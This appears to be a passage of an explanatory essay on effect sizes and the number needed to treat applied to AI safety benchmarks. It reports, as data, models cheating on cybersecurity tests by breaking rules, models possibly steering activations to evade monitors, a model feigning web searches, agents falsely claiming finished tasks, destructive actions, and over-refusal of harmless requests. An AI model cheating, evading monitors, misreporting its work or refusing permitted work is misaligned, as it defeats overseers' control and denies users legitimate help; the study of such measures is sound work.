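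The pwr package has separate functions for the two situations. Its help page for h, Champely's *Effect size calculation for proportions*, links to both, but its example uses the single-sample function, so a hurried reader could plausibly pick the wrong one. Kotawala does not claim that the error has affected published evaluations of language models.

The mental health study's requirement of 197 conversations per model matches the single-sample figure for an h of 0.20. For comparing a model with and without the safety layer, 197 is about right if both versions handle the same conversations and their results have a correlation of 0.5. If the two versions handle independent sets of conversations, each needs 392. Researchers should therefore report the assumed correlation as well as h in a power calculation.

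### How AI researchers have used h

Ackerman and colleagues proposed h in 2024 as a measure of robustness to rewording. They divided both h and its conventional thresholds by π, so that h runs from −1 to 1 and 0.064 is small, 0.159 medium and 0.255 large. They tested seven models on three datasets, comparing each original question with several altered versions.

The average change, counting its direction, was negligible in all but one of the 21 combinations of model and dataset, where it reached the "small" threshold. But the average *size* of the change, ignoring its direction, was at least small in most of them. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, Llama 3 answered 37% of the original questions correctly and 33% of the altered ones. Its average normalised h was −0.04, while the average size was 0.15. Rewording made some answers right and others wrong, and the two effects mostly cancelled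 out, so an h calculated from the overall accuracies would not show these changes.

The conventional labels fit this use poorly, though. Ackerman and colleagues calculated h separately for each question, and a model's score on a single original question is either 0 or 1, where the arcsine scale is steepest. If a model answers the original correctly but gets one of five altered versions wrong, the normalised h for that question is 0.295 in size. A single changed answer therefore counts as a "large" effect before averaging, and a threshold meant for comparing two groups has no clear meaning for the average.

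*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) used h more conventionally, to compare proportions from two experimental conditions. A model that could control its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, might evade monitors that read them. To test for this ability, the researchers told four open-weight models to repeat a fixed sentence and maximise a score, without telling them that the score came from their own activations. The score rewarded activations associated with, for example, positive sentiment in one condition and the opposite in another.

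After 50 rounds, the researchers used Cohen's h to compare how often the models described the sentence as positive, and Cohen's d, a similar measure for averages, to compare the activations. Of 120 tests across both outcomes, 45 were statistically significant in the expected direction, but the pattern was inconsistent, and one model, Qwen3-8B, accounted for 19 of the 45. All the effect sizes were below 0.5, and the researchers called them small.

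Under that description, "small" includes a wide range of effects. An h of 0.49 could mean that the share of sentences a model described as positive rose from 50% to 74%. In ObjexMT, the same word described an h of 0.115. A reader who saw only the word could not tell these results apart, but the two percentages behind each h would show the size of each gap.

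## Number needed to treat

The number needed to treat (NNT) is the reciprocal of the absolute risk reduction (ARR). It is a number of cases, whereas Cohen's h has no everyday unit. Because the NNT contains exactly the same information as the ARR, the disagreements about it concern how people calculate with it and interpret it.

### Why doctors wanted it

*An Assessment of Clinically Useful Measures of the Consequences of Treatment* (Laupacis, Sackett and Roberts, 1988) proposed the NNT as a way for doctors to compare treatments. Medical papers at the time mostly reported relative risks and odds ratios. *The number needed to treat* (Cook and Sackett, 1995) argues that relative measures are poor guides to treatment because they leave out the patient's baseline risk of the event.

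Cook and Sackett's example was the stroke trials discussed under relative risk. The five-year NNTs, 13 for moderately high blood pressure and 167 for mildly high, support treating the first group more vigorously, even though the relative reduction was 40% in both. Cook and Sackett used NNTs on ward rounds and found a number of patients more intuitive than a difference between probabilities.

An NNT also makes costs easy to calculate. If the better of two models costs one cent more per request and the NNT is 20, each avoided failure costs 20 cents.

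Like the ARR, the NNT does not depend on the number of patients, so Cook and Sackett go too far in saying that it conveys statistical as well as clinical significance.

### What a complete NNT includes

An NNT is incomplete without its comparator, outcome, population and period. *Personal perils* (Senn, 2018) gives an example from a trial of two drugs for an inflamed and damaged gullet. After eight weeks, 92.1% of patients on esomeprazole had healed, compared with 87.3% on pantoprazole, which gives an NNT of 21. After four weeks the gap was 8.7 percentage points, which gives an NNT of about 11.5. A comparison with a placebo would have given a different NNT again, since both drugs are highly effective.

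Authors often leave out the time period an NNT covers or get it wrong. *The Number Needed to Treat* (Suissa, 2015) describes a meta-analysis of 22 trials of tiotropium, a drug for chronic lung disease. The meta-analysis reported that doctors had to treat 16 patients "over one year" to prevent one flare-up, but the trials lasted from 3 to 48 months. The NNT was 72 in the three-month trials, 15 in the one-year trials and 250 in the four-year trials. *Number needed to treat (NNT) in clinical literature* (2017) found that 15 of 51 studies did not follow basic recommendations for calculating the measure.

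On a safety benchmark, the closest equivalent to the period is the number of attempts or steps the test allows. Suppose a harmful request gets past the baseline model 10% of the time and past the better model 5% of the time, and an attacker can repeat it. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts as follows.

| Attempts allowed | Baseline model fails | Better model fails | ARR | NNT |
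|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 5 points | 20 |
| 10 | 65% | 40% | 25 points | 4 |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 99.4% | 0.6 points | 170 |

The better model looks most valuable against an attacker who tries ten times and nearly useless against one who tries a hundred. The NNT for tiotropium also fell and then rose as follow-up lengthened, presumably because few patients have a flare-up within three months and many have one within four years, whichever treatment they receive.

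Incomplete observation causes a related problem. Suissa describes a hypothetical one-year trial in which follow-up ends early for 60% of the patients. A method that allows for the missing time gives an NNT of 77 for one of the drugs, but dividing events by patients gives 12. Tests of AI agents could have the same flaw if one model reaches its time or token limit more often than the other, because an interrupted run leaves less opportunity to misbehave.

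The NNT of 8.2 for kimi-k2 against gpt-4.1 in ObjexMT needs a sentence like this one:

*On the 2,817 ObjexMT dialogues, with one answer per dialogue at temperature 0, using kimi-k2 instead of gpt-4.1 gave on average one more correct statement of the attacker's aim for every 8.2 dialogues, where "correct" means a similarity score of at least 0.66 from the gpt-4.1 judge.*

This is much longer than "NNT 8.2", but it makes clear that the figure counts dialogues, not users or prevented attacks. The word "more" also matters because the NNT measures a net change. Higgins and colleagues use the full name "number needed to treat for an additional beneficial or harmful outcome" for the same reason.

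### Confidence intervals and the UK's cheating tests

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures how often AI models cheat. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters by hacking a simulated system, within a defined scope and set of rules. AISI counts an action as cheating if it breaks the rules or goes outside the scope to reach the goal by a shortcut, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking a system that is not the target.

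A language model reviewed the record of each run and flagged attempts to cheat. It may have missed some, so AISI treats the cheating rates as lower bounds. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, with 475 runs per model.

The ARR is 0.063, so the NNT is 1/0.063, or about 16. On average, using Claude Mythos Preview instead of GPT-5.4 meant one fewer run with a detected attempt to cheat for every 16 runs. Treating the runs as independent, the standard error of the ARR is

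SE = √(0.141 × 0.859/475 + 0.078 × 0.922/475) ≈ 0.020

and the 95% confidence interval for the ARR is 0.0235 to 0.1025. Taking the reciprocal of each limit and swapping their order gives an interval for the NNT of about 10 to 43. The upper limit is much further from 16 than the lower limit is, because reciprocals stretch small ARRs.

In the comparison of Claude Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.7, which cheated in 9.1% of runs, the ARR is 0.013 and the NNT is 77. The interval for the ARR runs from −0.022 to 0.048, and the reciprocals of these limits are −45 and 21. They can't be the limits of an interval for the NNT, because an interval from −45 to 21 would exclude the estimate of 77 and include impossible values such as 0.5.

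Altman (1998), in *Confidence intervals for the number needed to treat*, explains that the problem arises because infinity is in the middle of the scale, where there is no difference between the models. The extremes are an NNT of 1 and a number needed to harm (NNH) of 1. As the ARR falls from 0.048 towards zero, the NNT rises from 21 through 77 and 1,000 to infinity. A negative ARR means that the model that scored better is actually the worse one, and as the ARR falls further below zero, the NNH falls from infinity to 45.

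Altman suggests writing NNTB for benefit and NNTH for harm, and including infinity in the interval. The comparison with Claude Opus 4.7 becomes

NNTB 77 (NNTH 45 to ∞ to NNTB 21)

Replacing Opus with Claude Mythos Preview might prevent one cheating run in every 21, make no difference, or cause one extra cheating run in every 45. The table shows all four comparisons with Mythos.

| Baseline model | Cheating rate | ARR in points (95% interval) | NNT (95% interval) |
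|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 6.3 (2.3 to 10.3) | 16 (10 to 43) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 4.8 (1.0 to 8.6) | 21 (12 to about 100) |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 3.6 (−0.1 to 7.3) | 28 (NNTH about 700 to ∞ to NNTB 14) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 1.3 (−2.2 to 4.8) | 77 (NNTH 45 to ∞ to NNTB 21) |

The intervals for the ARR are all between seven and eight percentage points wide, but the intervals for the NNT differ greatly from one another. Rounding also affects the NNT. The published rates for the two Claude models give an NNT of 77, while the counts they correspond to, 43 and 37 runs out of 475, give 79. If several of the 475 runs were attempts at the same task, all the intervals should be wider. If the models faced the same tasks, a paired analysis might narrow them.

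Some papers omit the NNT's confidence interval when a result is not significant, or report only half of it. Altman cites a trial of two drugs for nausea that reported an NNT of −12.5 with an interval from −3.7 to infinity. The full interval also included an NNTB of 9.1, so the drug that appeared worse might have been better.

An NNT interval calculated by taking reciprocals is only as accurate as the ARR interval it comes from. *Strengths and pitfalls of NNT and NNH in early breast cancer* (2026) warns that the standard formula often gives intervals that are too narrow, and uses the Newcombe–Wilson method instead. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview, both methods give an interval of about 10 to 43. The choice of method matters more on a small test. If one model fails 5 of 50 items and another fails none, the NNT is 10, with an interval of 5 to 59 from the standard formula and 5 to 111 from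 the Newcombe–Wilson method.

### Hutton's objections

The statistician Jane Hutton has argued for many years that researchers should report the ARR instead of the NNT. In *Number needed to treat* (2000), Hutton judged the methods others had proposed for calculating the NNT's confidence intervals to be erroneous. Hutton's *Misleading Statistics* (2010) adds that the NNT is biased, has no simple value for "no difference", and doesn't work with ordinary arithmetic.

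Taking the reciprocal of the estimated ARR biases the NNT. Suppose the true ARR is 5 percentage points and a study is equally likely to estimate it as 3 or 7. The estimates are right on average, but the corresponding NNTs are 33 and 14, which average 24 instead of 20. If the estimated ARR has any chance of being exactly zero, the average NNT is undefined.

Altman's confidence interval for the NNT contains the true NNT whenever the interval for the ARR contains the true ARR, so the two intervals are equally reliable. Hutton's claim that nobody can provide reliable confidence intervals for the NNT therefore seems too strong, though the NNT's interval is much harder to read.

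The objection about arithmetic is more serious for anyone comparing several models. Moving from GPT-5.4 to Claude Opus 4.7 has an ARR of 5.0 points, and moving from Opus to Claude Mythos Preview has an ARR of 1.3 points. These add up to 6.3 points, the ARR for moving directly from GPT-5.4 to Mythos. The corresponding NNTs are 20, 77 and 16, and a reader has to convert the first two back to ARRs to get the third.

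Averaging NNTs is worse, because the result can look plausible. When the ObjexMT dialogues are split into quarters by length, the NNTs for kimi-k2 against gpt-4.1 are 5.5, 5.8, 7.9 and 125. Their average is 36, but the NNT for the whole benchmark is 8.2. The quarter in which the models hardly differed dominates the average. To combine NNTs correctly, an evaluator averages the ARRs, weighted by each group's share of the items, and then takes the reciprocal:

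(0.183 + 0.172 + 0.126 + 0.008)/4 ≈ 0.122, and 1/0.122 ≈ 8.2

Hutton recommends presenting the baseline risk and the ARR, which is good advice for benchmarks too. An NNT can accompany these figures, as long as nobody uses it for further calculations.

### Cases helped and cases harmed

If a change makes no case worse, an NNT of 10 means that one case in ten benefits and the other nine are unaffected. People often read it this way even when the change may have made some cases worse. The table below shows two ways success could rise from 50 cases in 100 to 60.

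| | Helped | Harmed | Succeed either way | Fail either way | NNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody harmed | 10 | 0 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Some harmed | 30 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 10 |

A clinical trial cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because each patient receives only one of the treatments. In the trial of gullet treatments, 4.8% of patients might have healed only on esomeprazole, and none only on pantoprazole. At the other extreme, 12.7% might have healed only on esomeprazole and 7.9% only on pantoprazole. Senn points out that the NNT is 21 in both cases.

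The difference matters for personalised medicine. In the first case, doctors should give everyone esomeprazole if cost and side effects are similar. In the second, they could heal every patient if they could work out who needed which drug. Senn criticises Nicholas Schork for inferring from NNTs, in a 2015 *Nature* article, that the ten best-selling American drugs help only 4% to 25% of their users.

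A yes-or-no outcome can also hide partial benefits. In a comment on Senn's essay, the epidemiologist Sander Greenland notes that every patient might benefit from a drug while only a few cross the threshold that defines success, such as surviving for five years. Likewise, an ObjexMT answer whose similarity score rises from 0.20 to 0.60 counts as no improvement, because the score is still below the threshold of 0.66.

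On a benchmark, an evaluator can see how both models did on every item. Only the better model gets the b helped items right, and only the baseline gets the c harmed items right. In the invented example of 1,000 items, b is 50 and c is 30. The NNT is 50, but the better model corrects one failure in every 20 items and introduces one in every 33.

Two pairs of models from Kotawala's analysis of MMLU-Pro show how much this can vary. The counts below are approximate, since they come from the published gaps and the total numbers of discordant questions.

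| Pair | NNT | Helped (b/N) | Harmed (c/N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection-70B and Arcee-Blitz | 53 | 14.0% | 12.1% |
| calme-3.1-78b and CalmeRys-78B-Orpo | 58 | 2.4% | 0.6% |

The two pairs have similar NNTs, but the better model in the first pair got about 1,450 questions wrong that the other model got right, compared with only about 76 in the second pair. Two accuracies alone are usually consistent with a wide range of helped and harmed shares. For kimi-k2 and gpt-4.1 on ObjexMT, the range runs from 12.2% of dialogues helped and none harmed to 51.0% helped and 38.8% harmed. The range is narrower when failures are rare, because the harmed items cannot outnumber the better model's failures. Publishing b/N and c/N next to the NNT would remove this uncertainty.

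### The dispute over counterfactuals

Medical researchers cannot directly count the patients a treatment helps or harms, but some have tried to estimate their numbers. In *Probabilities of Causation* (2000), Tian and Pearl studied the probability that a person would have one outcome with a treatment and the opposite outcome without it. This probability is counterfactual because it involves an outcome that did not happen.

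Mueller and Pearl (2022) argue in *Personalized Decision Making* that the NNT should be one divided by the probability of benefit, because "preventing" an event implies that it would otherwise have happened. The usual formula, 1/ARR, gives this value only if the treatment harms nobody, a condition called monotonicity. Otherwise it gives an upper bound. The esomeprazole trial shows only that the NNT in this sense is between about 8 and 21.

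They also show that data on people who choose their own treatment can narrow the range. In their invented example, a trial finds that 49% of men survive a disease with a drug and 21% without it. Outside the trial, 70% of men choose the drug. The survival rate is 70% among those who take it and also among those who avoid it. The numbers of helped and harmed men then follow in two steps:

- Men who avoid the drug and survive make up 21% of all men (0.3 × 0.7). The trial shows that only 21% of men would survive without the drug, so these are all of them. None of the men who chose the drug would have survived without it, and the drug therefore saved the 49% of all men who took it and survived.
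- The trial also shows that only 49% of men would survive with the drug, and those who chose it and survived account for all of them. The drug would therefore have killed the 21% who avoided it and survived.

The drug helps 49% of men and harms 21%. The usual formula gives an NNT of 3.6, and Mueller and Pearl's gives 2.0. Women have almost the same trial results as men but different survival rates when they choose for themselves whether to take the drug. The same reasoning shows that the drug helps 28% of women and harms none. These conclusions assume that the trial and the survey cover the same population, and that each person responds to the drug the same way whether they chose it or a researcher assigned it. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that clinical experts rarely rely on the second assumption.

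Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the approach "dangerously misguided". In their view, a decision should depend on the likely outcomes of each treatment, not on what would have happened under a treatment the patient did not receive. A man who knows only that his chance of survival is 49% with the drug and 21% without it should take the drug.

*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) replies that people can coherently give weight to counterfactual outcomes, and that statisticians should not tell them which preferences to have. Someone might reasonably consider it worse to kill a patient who would have lived than to fail to save one who would have died.

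Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, address another of Dawid and Senn's objections, that data rarely determine the probability of harm. They point out that an upper bound is often enough to make a decision. Suppose a doctor will accept a treatment only if the probability of harm is less than half the ARR. With an ARR of 28 points, the probability must be below 14%. In their example, the trial alone shows that it is at most 21%, and adding data on patients' own choices lowers this bound to 16%. If the treatment doesn't lower any type of patient's chance of recovery, the bound falls to 11.5% and the doctor can prescribe it.

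For a developer choosing one model to answer new requests, Dawid and Senn's position seems right if all failures are equally bad. Nobody receives both models' answers, and avoiding 50 failures while causing 30 leaves 20 fewer failures. The separate counts still matter if the new failures are more severe, or if users already rely on the old model for something the new one gets wrong. A developer can also use them to estimate the most that could be gained by using both models. In the invented example, the better model fails on 80 items, but a system that always picked the right model for each item would fail on only 50.

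### Which items really changed

Watson and Beckers allow outcomes to be partly random, as a language model's answers usually are, whereas Mueller and Pearl treat each patient's response as fixed.

Suppose the baseline model has a 50% chance of passing each item and the better model has a 60% chance. If each model answers each item once, we would expect 30% of items to look helped (0.6 × 0.5) and 20% to look harmed (0.4 × 0.5). These are the same figures as in the earlier table where some cases were harmed, but here the better model is more likely to pass every one of the items. Even two copies of the same model would disagree on some items. The counts of helped and harmed items from a single run therefore mix real differences with luck.

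Senn recommends giving patients each treatment several times to find out who really responds to which, for example by giving each person a placebo for two headaches and paracetamol for two others. This is often impractical in medicine but easy with language models. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, used a similar design to compare versions of two small open-weight models. Each version answered 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions on physics, law, psychology and economics ten times at a temperature of 0.7, giving 80,000 answers in total.

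Cacioli adapted the reliable change index, which clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error. For each question, the index divides the change in accuracy by the estimated standard error of that change. A value above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement, and one below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration. In practice, a version had to get at least two more or two fewer answers right out of ten to pass either threshold.

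Accuracy rose from 44.9% with Qwen 2.5 to 47.7% with Qwen 3, which gives an NNT of about 36. But about one in 7 questions improved (306) and about one in 8 got worse (254). The remaining 72% did not change reliably, often because both versions always got them right or always got them wrong. Among the questions that changed, the median shift was nine answers out of ten, so the update mostly replaced one set of correct answers with another.

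From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 38.6%, for an NNT of about 63. Changes again went in both directions, although the paper gives two different totals for the changed questions, 426 and 591. Llama got worse at physics but improved in the other three subjects. Qwen got worse only at law, so a lawyer who upgraded to Qwen 3 because of its higher overall score might have got less accurate answers.

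The index probably labels some random variation as reliable change. It uses the same standard error for every question in a comparison, but results vary most on questions that a model gets right about half the time. If both versions have a true accuracy of 50% on such a question, their scores over ten runs each will still differ by two or more correct answers about half the time. Cacioli acknowledges this simplification. It matters less for Qwen, because 84% of its changed questions shifted by at least four answers out of ten, and a shift that large would happen by chance at most about 12% of the time.

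Cacioli also checked how well a single run identifies the questions that changed, using one answer per question from each Llama version at temperature 0. Across 1,997 questions, this method flagged 329 as changed, and 83 of those (25%) had not changed reliably according to the ten-run test. It also missed 179 of the 425 questions (42%) that the ten-run test classified as changed. (The paper's abstract describes the 25% as a share of unchanged questions, but the 83 false alarms are only about 5% of those.)

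These were small models answering knowledge questions, and larger models might behave differently on safety tests. Still, an evaluator who reports b/N and c/N from one run per item should describe them as differences between two sets of answers. The evaluator would need repeated runs to identify the items on which one model is consistently better.

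## How often the tested situation arises in use

Every item on a safety benchmark contains the situation being tested, such as a request for help with self-harm, but most real messages do not. A benchmark failure rate therefore estimates only how often a model fails when the situation arises. An NNT of 20 benchmark items can correspond to thousands of ordinary messages if the situation is rare.

### The prevalence calculation

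Prevalence is the share of real interactions in which the situation arises. If the benchmark items resemble the real cases, and the failure cannot happen in other situations, then

failure rate per interaction = prevalence × benchmark failure rate

The table below shows the effect on each measure when the situation arises in one message in 1,000.

| Measure | On the benchmark | Per real message |
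|---|---|---|
| Baseline failure rate | 10% | 0.01% |
| Better model's failure rate | 5% | 0.005% |
| ARR | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| NNT | 20 | 20,000 |
| Relative risk | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cohen's h | 0.19 | 0.006 |

If the tested situation arises in 1 of every 1,000 requests, the ARR across all requests shrinks by a factor of 1,000 and the NNT grows by the same factor. Cohen's h shrinks roughly in proportion to the square root of the prevalence. The relative risk doesn't change, because both failure rates are multiplied by the prevalence, which cancels out. This holds within a single category of request, but across several categories the overall relative risk depends on how common each one is.

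Yu and colleagues recommend combining benchmark failure rates with estimates of prevalence. They illustrate this with 20 models' refusal rates on AIR 2024, multiplying the share of requests in each category that a model did not refuse by the category's share of WildChat queries. WildChat is a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT models in return for sharing their chats.

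Their figures for two models from 2024 give the following comparison.

| | Self-harm | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's failure rate | 18.9% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet's failure rate | 0% | 17.4% |
| Benchmark ARR | 18.9 points | 32.6 points |
| Benchmark NNT | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| Prevalence in WildChat | 0.05% | 5.93% |
| NNT in user queries | about 10,600 | about 52 |

The benchmark NNTs for self-harm and sexual content differ by less than a factor of two, but in user queries they differ by a factor of about 200. Using Claude 3 Sonnet instead of GPT-4o would avoid about 9 failures on self-harm and about 1,930 on sexual content per 100,000 queries.

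Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat has sampling bias and say they are not aiming for precise estimates. They argue that even a rough estimate of prevalence can change which risks look largest, and the example supports this.

The individual figures are less certain. All the self-harm scores are multiples of 1/90, which suggests that the category had only 90 prompts. If so, the 95% interval for the self-harm NNT is about 3.5 to 9 on the benchmark, or 7,000 to 18,000 queries in use, even if the prevalence is exactly right. The benchmark prompts may also differ from the WildChat messages in the same category. For example, someone who mentions self-harm to a chatbot may want support, and a refusal could be the wrong response.

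### Comparisons with real traffic

OpenAI has published enough data to test this calculation roughly. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. This matches WildChat's figure for self-harm, although the definitions probably differ.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares how often OpenAI's models failed in real ChatGPT conversations with their results on Challenging Prompts, a benchmark of real prompts that had previously made models misbehave. GPT-5.2 gave unsafe answers to 4.7% of the self-harm prompts and GPT-5.4 to 1.3%. Multiplying these rates by a prevalence of 0.05% predicts 2.4 and 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies, but the measured rates were 5.0 and 3.7.

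Both predictions are too low, the second by a factor of more than five, even though prompts selected for difficulty should make them too high. Perhaps some failures happen in conversations that OpenAI's prevalence estimate does not count. The predicted NNT of about 59,000 replies is fairly close to the measured 77,000, but only because the errors in the two rates largely cancel.

The relative risk also differed, at 0.28 on the benchmark and 0.74 in real use. The table compares GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2 on six of the nine categories for which Williams and colleagues give both kinds of data.

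| Category | Benchmark failure rate | Relative risk | Failures per 100,000 real replies | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 4.7% to 1.3% | 0.28 | 5.0 to 3.7 | 0.74 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7% to 0% | 0 | 13.2 to 11.4 | 0.86 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.1% to 2.9% | 1.4 | 24.9 to 15.9 | 0.64 |
| Hate | 2.1% to 5.7% | 2.7 | 17.8 to 39.0 | 2.2 |
| Sexual content | 3.9% to 6.7% | 1.7 | 88.7 to 110.2 | 1.2 |
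| Extremism | 0% to 0% | Undefined | 0.8 to 4.6 | 5.6 |

The benchmark predicted the change in real traffic reasonably well for hate, but it got the direction wrong for violent wrongdoing and missed a large rise in extremist content. Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. The real-traffic rates for self-harm are based on a few dozen failures at most, so the fall from 5.0 to 3.7 is not statistically significant.

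An earlier update to GPT-5 allows a second comparison. OpenAI reported how often the old and new versions met its standards on difficult test conversations. It also estimated how much substandard responses had decreased in real use.

| Topic | Failure rate on the tests | Relative risk on the tests | Relative risk in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% to 9% | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 73% to 8% | 0.11 | 0.35 |
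| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% to 3% | 0.06 | 0.20 |

For suicide and self-harm, the relative risks on the tests and in real use are similar. For the other topics, the share of failures remaining was about three times larger in real use than on the tests. One plausible reason is that OpenAI chose test conversations likely to produce bad responses, which leave more room for improvement than ordinary conversations do. OpenAI warns that the error rates on these tests are "not representative of average production traffic".

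OpenAI gave only relative reductions for real use, so outsiders can't calculate an ARR or NNT from them. The total number of messages matters too. Gizmodo's *OpenAI data shows hundreds of thousands of users display signs of mental health challenges* put ChatGPT's traffic in 2025 at about 18 billion messages a week. At that volume, even an NNT of 77,000 would mean over 230,000 fewer unsafe replies a week.

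### Testing on a sample of real conversations

Williams and colleagues propose a method that needs no separate estimate of prevalence. They take a random sample of recent conversations, remove everything after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. A language model then grades the replies. Because each kind of request appears in the sample about as often as in real use, the share of bad replies estimates the rate of bad replies in real use.

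The method was tested on 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across 60 comparisons from three model releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. When the actual rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for Challenging Prompts.

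The method did less well for GPT-5.4, where on average it was no better than assuming that each failure would be as common as it had been with GPT-5.2. It also underestimated "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the live product, which they consider fixable.

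Only the developer has recent private conversations, but outsiders can try the same approach with WildChat. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations. On average, the failure rates for three of the GPT-5 models were within a factor of about three of the real ones, which is encouraging for data that is two to three years old. But six categories related to agentic work, such as claiming to have finished a task, had errors about 37 times larger than the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it is a poor guide to how an AI agent will behave over a long task.

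All these estimates describe the model's replies, not harm to the people who receive them, which only studies of users can measure.

### Severity and expected losses

To take account of severity as well, Yu and colleagues multiply the failure rate by both the prevalence and the cost of each failure, which gives an expected loss. Their example estimates what copyright infringement might cost a small chatbot service in a year, with each factor rounded to the nearest power or half-power of ten:

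- GPT-4 Turbo failed on about 0.6% of copyright-related jailbreak attempts in the benchmark HarmBench (rounded to 1%).
- Known jailbreak prompts appear in about 1% of WildChat interactions.
- There are about 3,900 new US copyright lawsuits a year and roughly two million takedown notices, or about one lawsuit per 500 notices (rounded to one in 1,000).
- A service with 1,000 daily users who each send ten queries a day handles 3.65 million queries a year.
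- A typical award of damages is about $31,600.

Multiplying these figures gives an expected loss of about $10,000 a year, or about $12,900 without the rounding. Halving the benchmark failure rate would halve the expected loss.

Yu and colleagues offer this to illustrate the method, and encourage readers to substitute their own values. They note that many jailbreaks have nothing to do with copyright, and that some people ask for copyrighted text without a jailbreak. They also acknowledge that AI failures often arise from interactions between people, institutions and software that a product of probabilities leaves out. They respond that engineers in nuclear power and aviation face the same problem, and use such estimates alongside other methods to compare orders of magnitude.

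Two of the inputs could be far off. An expected loss should use the *average* award, which a few very large awards pull well above the typical one. If the awards follow a lognormal distribution with the spread Yu and colleagues report, the average is about 13 times higher, and the expected loss rises to about $165,000. But the calculation assumes that every infringing answer leads to a takedown notice, which seems unlikely for private chats.

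Severity can also change from one model to the next. According to *Overview*, part of an online summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, destructive actions fell from 25% to 0.8% over two model generations, a relative risk of about 0.03. But Anthropic warned that the model's greater ability makes its rare misaligned actions more serious. If each destructive action did more than 31 times as much damage as before, total expected damage would have risen.

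Harm may not be proportional to the number of failures. Yu and colleagues suggest that doubling the failure rate on extremist content might more than double the harm, because such material can spread through social networks.

### Refusing harmful requests and harmless ones

A model could avoid every harmful answer by refusing every request, and reducing harmful answers often leads to more refusals of harmless requests. On cybersecurity tests of the coding tool Claude Code, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

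*Section 8*, another part of the online summary, gives both rates from the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. (A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model.)

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses to harmful requests | 0.73% | 2.16% | 1.43 points |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.71% | 0.06% | 0.65 points |

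Choosing Opus 4.6 over Mythos Preview avoids one harmful response per 70 harmful requests (the NNT) and causes one extra refusal per 154 harmless requests (the NNH). These numbers can't be compared directly because they count different kinds of request. An evaluator first has to convert both to requests of any kind, which requires knowing what share of requests are harmful.

| Share of requests that are harmful | NNT, all requests | NNH, all requests | Extra refusals per harmful response avoided |
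|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 700 | 171 | 4 |
| 1% | 7,000 | 155 | 45 |
| 0.1% | 70,000 | 154 | 454 |

If 1% of requests are harmful, Opus is the better choice only if one harmful response is more than 45 times as bad as one needless refusal. Many people would accept 45 needless refusals to prevent one response that explains how to build a weapon, but perhaps not to prevent one that answers a question about recreational drugs. Opus would prevent as many harmful responses as it adds needless refusals only if about 31% of all requests were harmful.

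Almost all of Mythos Preview's extra harmful responses were to requests about illegal and controlled substances, where it failed more than 25% of the time and Opus less than 5%. The NNT is below 5 for those requests, while the models hardly differ on other harmful requests. The service's share of drug-related requests is therefore more useful for this decision than its overall share of harmful requests. The NNH may be too low for ordinary use if the harmless test requests were more likely to provoke refusals than typical messages are.

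### No observed failures

Claude 3 Sonnet refused every self-harm request in AIR 2024, but this doesn't show that it always would. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 90 prompts, the bound is 3.3%.

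*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to tests that try to provoke harmful outputs. AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a model that passes them all could still have a failure rate of up to 0.57%. The next table shows how easily a test of that size can miss rarer failures.

| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 520 prompts | Prompts needed to cut that chance to 5% |
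|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 |

The largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough to give useful evidence about common failures, but far too small to do so for rare and catastrophic ones.

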